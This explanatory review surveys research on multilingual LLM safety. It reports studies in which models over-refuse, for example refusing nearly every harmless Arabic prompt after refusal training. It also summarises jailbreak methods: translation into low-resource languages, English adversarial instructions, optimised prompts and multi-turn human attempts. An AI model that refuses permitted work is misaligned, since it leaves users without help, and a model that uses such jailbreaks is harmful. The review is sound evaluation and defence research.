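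Whether a model complies more often in English or in a low-resource language can depend on the prompts. On HarmBench, Gemma-4-31B complied more often with English prompts than with translated ones, but on a second set, drawn from WildGuardMix, it complied with 0.8% of the English prompts and 3.2% of the translated ones.

The strongest commercial models now get perfect scores on some multilingual safety tests. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for safety, both in English alone and across the benchmark's four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. A quarter of the overall sample is English, so its average in the other three languages was about 0.49. DeepSeek V3.2 was slightly safer overall (0.52) than in English (0.49). Perfect scores in these four languages are little evidence of how safe a model is in Hmong or Guaraní.

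*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, by Marx and Dunaiski, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on MultiJail prompts machine-translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 complied with more than 10% of single plain requests in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because the researchers kept only the 47 prompts per language with the best translations.

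Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets past current models' refusals. They support this by comparing their results with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, but that rate is for Swahili requests combined with an adversarial instruction in English. The 2023 rate for plain Swahili requests on the same model was 7.94%, so the comparison does not show an improvement. The drop in the rate for Zulu, from 53% on GPT-4 to under 10% on most of the newer models, is better evidence, although the prompts were different.

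### Models that comply most in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They tested most models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of 10 languages, producing about 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as safe. Two human evaluators checked 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a response was safe in 93% and 97% of cases.

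A raw jailbreak rate does not show whether a failure comes from the model, the prompt or the language. To separate them, the team used item response theory, which exam designers use to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ( α(i) × [ θ(j) + δ(j,L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i,L) ] )

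The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ(j) | The model's general safety |
| δ(j,L) | How much safer this model is in language L than in English (negative if less safe) |
| β(i) | How hard it is to respond safely to this prompt in English |
| γ(L) | The difficulty that language L adds to every prompt, for every model |
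| τ(i,L) | The difficulty particular to this prompt in this language |
| α(i) | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In an invented example, α is 1 and a model's safety θ exceeds the difficulty β of the passport request by 2. The model responds safely to the English request 88% of the time. If the model's safety is 0.5 lower in Swahili and the language makes every prompt 0.3 harder, the number in brackets falls to 1.2 and the probability to 77%. If a clumsy translation makes this one prompt another 1.5 harder, the probability falls to 43%.

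Without further assumptions, we can't tell from the responses how much each of these terms contributed to a failure. If every model does badly in Swahili, the language may be harder, the models may all be weaker in it, or most of the prompts may have gone wrong in translation. Zhang and colleagues therefore set δ, γ and τ to zero in English. They also picked 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all the languages and kept τ close to zero for those.

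They tested this choice on simulated data, where they knew which prompts behaved alike. When the simulated data resembled the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen prompts were wrong, depending on how many prompts were unsuitable. The split between γ and τ is therefore uncertain, but the raw jailbreak rates do not depend on it.

Compliance rates were highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 for Claude. Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so counting models is more informative, and 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. The difference between languages was large for only some of these. Grok complied with 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and its versions without a reasoning step complied with 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek complied with only about 3% of requests across all ten languages,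 which left little room for a large difference. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the studies from 2023.

To check whether poor comprehension explained the lower rates outside English, the team had GPT-4.1-mini look for signs of misunderstanding in Grok's responses. It flagged 4.0% of Javanese responses, 1.8% of Swahili responses and less than 1% of those in Bengali and English. With those responses removed, the jailbreak rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. The check could have missed fluent answers to misunderstood questions, because it counted any engagement with the content as genuine. But the researchers also read 300 prompts and responses from the models that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

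On XSafety, another multilingual dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, the same number as on MultiJail. But eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok configurations dropped out. As with Gemma, whether a model does worse in English can depend on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues do not know why some models comply with harmful requests more often in English. The prompts were originally written in English and may work best in that language, but that alone does not explain why only some models showed the pattern, since all were given the same prompts. Developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and refusal.

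Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages. Across ten repetitions of each prompt, the same model more often refused a request on one attempt and complied with it on another. Tests that run each prompt only once, as most do, are therefore noisier in these languages.

### How much translation matters

Although MultiJail used native speakers, some of its translations are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and they found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it, and "drugs" became "medicine". In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

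Errors like these can inflate the jailbreak rate. A model may answer a question because the translation softened it, and the judge may still count some of its answers as harmful. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language. The original prompts were also less clearly harmful than the dataset's name suggests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number.

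Across the whole dataset, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ (a correlation of about −0.10). Bad translations produced some of the most extreme cases, but they were too few to explain most of the differences between languages.

The 1% may also be an underestimate. The automatic quality scores behind it correlated only weakly with native speakers' judgments, averaging 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese. Most of MultiJail is also translated well, so quality varies little within it. Translation quality could matter much more in a dataset machine-translated into Zulu or Hmong.

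When Deng and colleagues replaced MultiJail's human translations with machine translations, GPT-3.5's average jailbreak rate across the dataset's non-English languages rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%.

A correctly translated prompt can still mean something different to a reader from another culture. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or less specific in the new language.

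Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of local content by putting local groups, institutions and events into their translated prompts. This lowered the jailbreak rate for five of seven models on HarmBench and raised it for the other two. With the wording held fixed, prompts with local details and prompts with generic ones got harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that worked in either version worked in both. A test that only translates American examples can therefore give a reasonable average and still miss many of the requests that a local user could get answered.

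### Plain requests, adversarial prompts and conversations

A language that is safer for plain requests may be less safe for adversarial ones. Atil and colleagues compared plain HarmBench requests with two published adversarial methods, one based on formal logic and the other on a single prompt optimised against GPT-4o. The table shows their results averaged over the six models they tested.

| Language | Plain requests | Logic-based method | Optimised prompt |
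|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| Spanish | 6.9% | 46.4% | 55.8% |
| Arabic | 10.5% | 55.1% | 65.1% |
| Swahili | 24.3% | 39.3% | 67.8% |
| Bengali | 26.9% | 42.1% | 71.4% |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 29.0% | 54.2% |

Under the logic-based method, the order of the languages largely reverses. English goes from one of the safest to the least safe, and Telugu from the least safe to the safest. Atil and colleagues suggest that models need to be good at a language to follow a complicated adversarial prompt in it. Some of Telugu's apparent safety may also come from models misunderstanding the prompts, since the rates leave out invalid answers.

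Their broader claim, that high-resource languages are more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, holds less well for the optimised prompt. Bengali and Swahili still had higher average compliance rates than English with it. Models also differed widely. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 99.5% of the optimised prompts in English and 71.0% in Telugu. Claude Sonnet 4 refused or deflected all of them in English but complied with 47.5% in Swahili, 44.0% in Turkish and 45.0% in Chinese, even though Chinese is a high-resource language.

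The 2023 results also suggest that an adversarial prompt works only if the model understands it. When Deng and colleagues added an adversarial instruction in English to MultiJail requests in other languages, GPT-3.5's average jailbreak rate rose from 10% to 81%, with similar rates in high- and low-resource languages. When they translated the instruction as well, the average rate fell to 59%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages.

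Conversations are even harder to compare across languages. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection in which people had used several turns of English to get harmful answers from models. They machine-translated the user's messages and replayed them without adapting them to the model's responses. Native speakers then held their own conversations from the same starting points, adapting to the responses. The table shows the share of conversations that produced a harmful answer.

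| Language | Automatic replay | Human speaker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

These rates are far above the same study's rates for single requests, and English is among the least safe languages. But the collection contains only conversations that had already succeeded as jailbreaks in English, which raises English's rate relative to the other languages when they are replayed. Zulu and Xhosa also produced more gibberish and irrelevant answers, so their lower rates are not good evidence of stronger refusal.

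Marx and Dunaiski call better translation the critical factor in human speakers' higher success in Zulu and Xhosa. Their English results cast doubt on this, because human speakers raised the English rate by 15 points, more than in Zulu or Xhosa, with no translation needed. Adapting to the model's responses may therefore explain much of the improvement. The choice of models may explain some of it too, since the human speakers tested only three models, while the automatic averages appear to cover all seven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Individual skill also mattered, as success rates for the three Zulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%.

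### Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala

On *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for West African languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. These are refusal rates, not jailbreak rates.

The design probably exaggerates the gap. The English requests are direct, while those in the other languages pursue the same aim under the guise of history, folklore or role-play, so the comparison changes the kind of prompt along with the language. A program also counts a response as a refusal only if it is very short or contains an English phrase such as "I cannot", so it would count a long refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

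With only 14 requests per language, each response shifts the rate by about seven points. Faruna defines a measure of the share of English refusal lost in each language, but reports simple differences instead. For Igala, the paper gives 0.55, which is the English refusal rate of 90% minus the Igala rate of 35%, while the formula gives 0.61.

Another study of Yoruba found that the gap depends on the model. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's jailbreak rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model in the same family as the one Faruna tested, had a jailbreak rate 7 points lower in Yoruba than in English. The rate was also lower in Yoruba for Aya 101 (by 35 points), Llama 3.1 8B (by 23) and Qwen3 32B (by 12). The researchers attribute these three results to poor comprehension, for which Aya 101 scored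 only 0.28 out of 1.

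## What happens when refusal is trained in the target language

Researchers have tried to fix missing refusals in Hausa or Arabic by training models to refuse in that language, mostly with machine-translated examples. Some models became much better at refusing harmful requests, some became less safe, and some refused everything.

### Early results with Llama 2

In 2024, *The Language Barrier* compared the effect of such training in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). The researchers started from a version of Llama-2-7B that had only been pretrained. They machine-translated an English dataset of human preferences and trained the model in all ten languages together, either on example answers or with a reward model. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, whose training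 data Meta has not described in detail. The table shows what share of the responses relevant to the request were harmful.

| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

All three kinds of training helped more in the high-resource languages. But these figures exclude irrelevant responses, which were the majority. Before training, only 33.0% of responses in the high-resource languages and 24.8% in the low-resource ones were relevant. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant responses gives a rough jailbreak rate over all prompts. Training on example answers lowered this rate from about 26% to 22% in the high-resource languages and left it at about 20% in the low-resource ones. Training still helped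 less in the low-resource languages, but the model was never more harmful in them overall, because so many of its responses were irrelevant.

The reward model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, or 49.9% with an improved training method. The low-resource figures are almost certainly the source of the 49–50% that Lucas and colleagues give for reward models in general. But they come from one reward model, which was trained on machine translations and was not very accurate in the high-resource languages either.

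The researchers trace the problem to pretraining, where the model saw very little text in the low-resource languages. To test this, they gave the same example answers to a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful share was 2.4 points lower in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap between them.

Poor translations may also have held the training back. In work on Hindi by Paul and colleagues, described in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 carefully translated and filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Leaving out the target language does not seem to solve this, because *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety training data in high-resource languages did not reliably improve behaviour in other languages unless the training also included some data in those languages.

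### Refusal and confusion in Hausa

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, October 2026), which shares some authors with the review, reports an experiment in Hausa. The researchers used Google Translate to turn 10,000 English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into Hausa. Editors then corrected 3,000 of them and left the rest unchanged. They fixed the grammar and the level of formality, replaced Western organisations with local ones, and restored harmful meanings that the translation had softened.

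The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the better answers, once with the 3,000 corrected examples and once with all 10,000, and then applied DPO to both models. Gemini judged the responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts. It also rated, from 0 to 1, the helpfulness of the answers to the harmless prompts and the writing quality of the responses to the harmful ones.

| Version | Harmful prompts with a "safe" response | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality |
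|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 3,000 examples, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 examples, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The paper calls the first column the refusal rate, and it is perfect even for the untrained model. But Gemini was told to count any harmless response as safe, whether or not it was a refusal. Asked in Hausa how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, the untrained model rambled about the shop. The researchers point out that the model looked safe mainly because its Hausa was too poor to help anyone do harm.

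Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *AfriGuard*. They tested a range of models in ten African languages, including Hausa, with prompts that native speakers had checked. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because they didn't command the language well enough, which the team calls "incidental non-assistance".

The Hausa team also concludes that the decision to refuse transfers more easily than the fluency needed to express it. They say training on example answers taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when to, because DPO cut refusals of harmless prompts to 11%. But both DPO versions score almost the same as the untrained model in every column of the table, so DPO may just have undone most of the earlier training. The sample responses suggest this too. One DPO version also rambled about the candle shop, and both answered in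 Chinese when asked a harmless question about a millet dish, as the untrained model had.

The team did not show that the decision to refuse transfers, because their safety score does not count actual refusals. Other evidence suggests that it does not transfer, since Aziz and colleagues found that the same Qwen model often recognised harm in low-resource languages without refusing.

Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples clearly helped the training on example answers. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 40.5% to 24.5%, and the writing improved. The extra data made almost no difference to DPO, which the researchers attribute to uncorrected pairs in which both answers were safe. They present this as a test of data quality against quantity, but the larger set contains the smaller one, and no version used uncorrected data alone. The helpfulness scores are also doubtful, because Gemini seems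 to have given fluent answers higher scores. It rated as helpful an answer that described the millet dish as an organisation that looks after animals.

### Copying refusals from a stronger model

A developer can use distillation instead of translating refusals, by having a stronger model write them in each language and training a weaker model to reproduce them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its responses to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Hindi, and trained three small open models on them. They tested the models on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as judge. The last column of the table comes from a second run that used only the teacher's simplest refusals.

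| Model | Jailbreak rate before | After all teacher responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Training on a safer model's responses made Gemma much less safe, raising its jailbreak rate by 16.6 percentage points. Repeated runs also showed an increase, with rates averaging 19.7%. Qwen's smaller increase was also statistically significant, but Llama's was not, and three of Llama's four runs ended slightly below its starting rate. Gemma's rate rose by 14 points in high-resource languages and 18 in low-resource ones, so the damage was not limited to languages it knew poorly.

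The researchers blame the more nuanced answers from the teacher, o1-mini. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini condemned him but also discussed motorways and unemployment. After training, Gemma answered the same question by listing his ideas and explaining why they had appealed to people. A classifier model labelled 33% of the teacher's responses as nuanced "boundary" answers and 57% as simple refusals.

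Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than before training and reduced the damage to Gemma. This doesn't prove that the boundary answers caused the damage, because the second training set was also little more than half the size of the first and left out the remaining 10% of the teacher's responses, which could include harmful or meaningless ones. The researchers also don't report how often the models refused harmless requests, and training only on short refusals could easily have made them refuse more requests of every kind. The models still answered school maths problems, but their accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower than before training.

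MultiJail also includes Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data. Before training, 87% of Qwen's responses in Swahili were invalid, meaning irrelevant or not proper sentences. Training made its answers in both languages more coherent, but the unsafe share rose by about as much as the invalid share fell. This is the opposite of the Hausa team's conclusion, since Qwen's command of the languages improved without a matching increase in refusals. Llama's invalid answers in Javanese, by contrast, halved and were mostly replaced by safe ones, and its jailbreak rate fell by about 3% in both languages.

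### Adversarial training in six languages

Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, report a 75% average reduction in jailbreak rate with a more elaborate method. While the model processes a harmful request, an algorithm alters its activations at several layers to push it towards a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse anyway. After each language, the team trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. They started with Llama-2-7B-chat, which already had refusal training, and applied the method in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic. They kept Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese for testing only.

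On plain HarmBench requests, the average jailbreak rate over the nine languages fell from about 4.1% to 1.0%, a relative reduction of 75% but a drop of only about three percentage points. This was the better of two versions, and its ordinary training conversations were all in English. When the team machine-translated those conversations as well, the average fell only to about 2.0%. The team suspects that poor translations caused the smaller drop, since some consisted of one word repeated over and over.

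The rate also fell in the three languages outside the training data, from 5.5% to 2.0% in Mandarin, from 5.9% to 0.1% in Greek and from 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese. Using the same method in English alone was less successful. It lowered the rate in Korean, Arabic, Greek and Vietnamese, but raised it in Spanish, Mandarin and even English, where it went from 4.7% to 7.0%.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for low-resource languages. The rates in Swahili and Amharic were already 0.5% and 0.4% before training, so they could hardly fall further. The judge was also unreliable in those two languages. In a check on responses to harmless requests, it labelled 76% correctly in English, 25% in Arabic and none in Swahili or Amharic. The test used 100 prompts per language, so the fall in Arabic from 4.5% to 0.1% is a difference of four or five responses.

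### Too much refusal in Standard Arabic

None of these studies shows in detail how training trades off refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. The most thorough attempt is *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), which reports 130 training runs on five models. Two are Arabic-centric (ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B), and the others are Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

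The team machine-translated harmful prompts from an English dataset into Standard Arabic and paired them with refusals for training. They tested on AraSafe, a set of 12,077 prompts written by people, mostly in Standard Arabic. Of these, 1,254 are harmful and 10,823 are harmless. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, which gives harmful-prompt refusal (H) and benign refusal (B).

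The team first trained the models on refusals alone, using 32 examples per step. The table shows H after a given number of steps, with B in brackets.

| Steps | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% (19.3%) | 74.6% (29.2%) | 79.9% (10.4%) | 71.0% (9.5%) | 70.0% (8.2%) |
| 5 | 92.3% (30.0%) | 87.5% (46.3%) | 92.7% (26.5%) | 72.3% (9.5%) | 74.2% (9.4%) |
| 10 | 100.0% (99.9%) | 99.9% (96.0%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 85.2% (15.7%) | 92.0% (18.4%) |
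| 15 | 100.0% (100.0%) | 100.0% (96.2%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 90.1% (23.4%) | 98.0% (38.6%) |
| 30 | 100.0% (99.9%) | 100.0% (96.8%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 100.0% (82.8%) | 99.8% (85.4%) |

After training on 320 examples, Llama refused every prompt in the test, harmful or not. ALLaM and Fanar refused nearly all of them, and the Qwen models took about three times as long to reach that point.

The wording of the refusals may contribute to such a collapse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split training answers into a stock refusal statement and an explanation of why the request is harmful. The stock statements made models more likely to react to superficial features of a prompt and so to refuse harmless requests. Training on the explanations alone reduced these false refusals and rarely made the models less safe.

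Zbib and colleagues instead mixed the refusals with helpful answers to harmless prompts. They tried several proportions for each model and, among the versions with an H of at least 90%, kept the one with the lowest B. For four models, the best mix was 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals. For Fanar, the best mix had 20% refusals.

| Model | H before | H after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
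| ALLaM | 86.2% | 92.3% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| Fanar | 74.7% | 90.0% | 28.8% | 14.0% |
| Llama | 79.6% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3B | 71.1% | 92.8% | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 69.9% | 92.4% | 8.3% | 18.6% |

After refusal training in the target language, ALLaM and Fanar refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. The other three models refused far more harmful prompts, but also at least twice as many harmless ones. On this test set, Qwen 7B refused about 280 more harmful prompts and about 1,120 more harmless ones than before. Raising the required refusal rate on harmful prompts (H) from 90% to 95% would add between 8 and 23 points to the refusal rate on harmless prompts (B), depending on the model. No version of Fanar reached an H of 95%.

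The Qwen models needed the helpful examples less than the collapse suggests. After 10 steps of training on refusals alone, Qwen 7B had an H of 92.0% and a B of 18.4%, almost the same as after mixed training. But B had doubled five steps later, so stopping at step 10 would have been luck. The mix made a real difference for ALLaM, whose B at an H of 92.3% was 30.0% with refusals alone and 16.5% with the mix.

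The figures for the mixed training probably overstate slightly how well it works, because the team used the same test prompts to choose the versions and to report their results. They repeated the chosen runs with two other random seeds, and the results barely changed. Only Fanar fell below an H of 90%, in one of its three runs.

Zbib and colleagues also applied DPO after the mixed training, and its effect depended on the model. It lowered both H and B in Qwen 7B (to 89.5% and 13.7%), Qwen 3B and ALLaM, but raised both in Llama (to 96.2% and 31.3%). For Fanar, they tested DPO only with a different set of harmless pairs, which raised H to 97.2% and B to 30.1%. Adding Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model that does not officially support Arabic, lowered H in four of the five trained models. This is odd, since one would expect a filter to add refusals.

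Human annotators also examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Of these, 25 gave harmful help, 9 were unclear refusals (such as those mixed with some harmful content), 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 redirected the user to something safe.

### Dialects, Arabizi and noisy text

All the harmful training prompts were in Standard Arabic, so the team wanted to test the models on other ways people write Arabic. They used software to convert a separate set of 730 prompts, 210 of them harmful, from Standard Arabic into four other forms: Egyptian, Levantine (the dialects of Lebanon, Syria and their neighbours), Arabizi and "noisy" Arabic, in which a program had altered the text. These results are for the models before the team's training, again with B in brackets after H.

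| Model | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 94.8% (10.8%) | 95.2% (31.3%) | 94.8% (17.1%) | 70.0% (45.0%) | 91.9% (33.8%) |
| Fanar | 93.3% (5.8%) | 88.1% (7.7%) | 88.1% (5.2%) | 43.8% (3.3%) | 86.2% (8.7%) |
| Llama | 94.3% (16.0%) | 86.7% (24.8%) | 88.6% (22.1%) | 83.8% (49.6%) | 89.0% (30.8%) |
| Qwen 3B | 86.2% (6.0%) | 71.4% (8.3%) | 78.1% (5.8%) | 22.9% (14.6%) | 78.6% (14.0%) |
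| Qwen 7B | 88.6% (4.0%) | 73.8% (7.5%) | 77.1% (5.6%) | 30.0% (8.3%) | 72.9% (9.8%) |

Egyptian lowered H by about 15 points in the Qwen models and by 5 to 8 in Fanar and Llama. ALLaM refused as many harmful prompts in Egyptian as in Standard Arabic but almost three times as many harmless ones, a difference that a test with only harmful prompts would have missed.

Every model did much worse in Arabizi. Fanar and the Qwen models failed to refuse most harmful prompts. Llama and ALLaM still refused most of them, but also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. H exceeded B by 78 to 88 points in Standard Arabic, depending on the model, but by only 8 to 41 points in Arabizi, so even the models with a high H distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless prompts.

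The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In Standard Arabic, Fanar had an H of 93.3% and a B of 5.8% on this set, compared with 74.7% and 28.8% on AraSafe.

Because software produced the Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and noisy prompts, they may differ from what people type. Two annotators checked 30 prompts in each form and found 27 natural or mostly natural in Egyptian and in Levantine, but only 22 in Arabizi and in noisy text. In Arabizi, another six were understandable but unnatural, and two made no sense or had changed their meaning. Two bad prompts in 30 could account for only a small part of a drop of 50 or 60 points. The unnatural prompts are a bigger concern, since a model might do better with the spellings that Arabic speakers use. The judge was also less accurate in Arabizi than in the other forms.

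The team then gave the Arabizi prompts to the models that had been through the mixed training in Standard Arabic.

| Model | H before | H after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 70.0% | 74.8% | 45.0% | 43.3% |
| Fanar | 43.8% | 53.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama | 83.8% | 88.6% | 49.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 22.9% | 34.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 30.0% | 43.3% | 8.3% | 11.2% |

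H rose in all five models, so some of the training carried over to another script. But none reached 90%, and both Qwen models still failed to refuse most harmful requests. Llama has the highest H in the table, but its B rose by more than its H, so it became slightly worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. With only 210 harmful prompts, the smaller changes are uncertain. The 95% intervals for H before and after training overlap in every model except Qwen 7B, although a prompt-by-prompt comparison might detect smaller differences.

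The paper reports results for the trained models on these prompts only in Arabizi, so it is unknown whether the training improved refusal in Egyptian or Levantine. These dialects share a script with the training data and might have benefited more. The paper also does not report results for the same prompts in Standard Arabic after training, which would show how much of the improvement was lost in Arabizi. Zbib and colleagues suggest that the training only partly carried over to Arabizi because all the harmful examples were translations into Standard Arabic. They could not test this because they did not train any model on refusals in Arabizi or a dialect.

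## How language codes divide Arabic, and which Arabic safety tests use

Zbib and colleagues specify which kind of Arabic each of their results is for. Many safety tests are labeled only "Arabic" or with the code ar, which covers 28 languages in ISO 639-3. Readers have to check how a test's makers wrote or translated the prompts to find out which of the 28 it contains.

### How the codes work

ISO, the international standards body, has several lists of language codes. ISO 639-1 has two-letter codes for major languages, including ar for Arabic. ISO 639-2, which libraries use for cataloguing, has a few hundred three-letter codes, including ara for Arabic. ISO 639-3, published in 2007, is meant to cover every known language, living or extinct, and has almost 8,000 entries. A 2023 edition of the standard replaced the separate parts but kept the codes.

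ISO 639-3 takes most of its languages from *Ethnologue*, a catalogue by the missionary organisation SIL International, which also maintains the codes. *Ethnologue* split Arabic into many languages, but libraries already filed all Arabic works under ara. ISO 639-3 therefore keeps ara as a macrolanguage and links the individual languages to it. For example, ara and ary are both correct codes for a novel in Moroccan Arabic.

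Macrolanguages exist to match old language codes to new ones, so they do not mark any particular degree of similarity. Hindi and Urdu speakers can hold a conversation with each other, but no macrolanguage covers both languages because the older lists already gave each its own code.

The 28 languages under ara range from Standard Arabic (arb) and Egyptian (arz) to Cypriot Arabic (acy), Uzbeki Arabic (auz) and a creole from South Sudan (pga). The codes do not follow national borders. Within Egypt, the Arabic of Upper Egypt (aec) and an eastern Bedouin variety (avl) have separate codes. Several varieties spoken in Saudi Arabia also have codes, but there is none for "Saudi Arabic". Maltese descends from Arabic but has its own code outside the macrolanguage.

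SIL considers changes to the codes once a year and has retired two of those under ara. It dropped bbz, for Babalia Creole Arabic, in January 2020 because no such language exists. In early 2023 it merged South Levantine (ajp) into North Levantine (apc), which now covers all Levantine Arabic. Older datasets keep the two separate. *ReSeTOX* (2023), a study of machine translations that add toxic language, reports separate results for ajp and apc. Counting languages by current codes would give one fewer for the same data.

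Safety researchers usually label dialects by country or region instead. The table shows roughly which codes their labels correspond to.

| Label in a safety test | Main ISO 639-3 codes |
|---|---|
| Egyptian | arz, sometimes with aec |
| Moroccan | ary |
| Syrian, Lebanese, Palestinian or Levantine | apc |
| Saudi | ars (Najdi), acw (Hijazi) and afb (Gulf) |
| Nile Valley | arz, aec and apd (Sudanese) |
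| North African | ary, arq (Algerian), aeb (Tunisian) and ayl (Libyan) |

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts in Standard Arabic and five dialects, counts Syrian and Lebanese as two varieties, although they share one ISO code.

The three-letter codes also leave out the script. Moroccan Arabic has the code "ary" whether it is written in Arabic letters or in Arabizi, even though the script affects how often models refuse. Some datasets add a script tag to the code, as *ReSeTOX* does with "ary_Arab".

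### One language or many

The case for counting Arabic as many languages rests on how people speak. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) notes that the dialects can differ from Standard Arabic and from one another in sounds, word forms, grammar and meaning. Two people who cannot follow each other's everyday speech, like some Moroccans and Iraqis, would normally count as speakers of different languages. ISO 639-3 relies mainly on mutual intelligibility and shared vocabulary to separate languages.

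The argument for counting Arabic as one language is that speakers from Morocco to Iraq share Standard Arabic and its literature, and generally regard their dialects as forms of one language. ISO 639-2 gives more weight to a shared written tradition, which helps explain why it has a single code for Arabic.

Even linguists who agree that Arabic is many languages disagree about how many. Keleg and colleagues point out that two language catalogues, *Ethnologue* and Glottolog, recognise 28 and 37 Arabic dialects respectively. The linguists Morey, Post and Friedman object to ISO 639-3 partly because it makes one division official, when neighbouring dialects differ only gradually and could be divided in many ways. They also worry that governments could use the codes to override what speakers call their own language. Martin Haspelmath, another linguist, accepts most of their criticisms but adds that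 it rarely matters to linguists whether they are describing a language, a dialect or a group of closely related languages.

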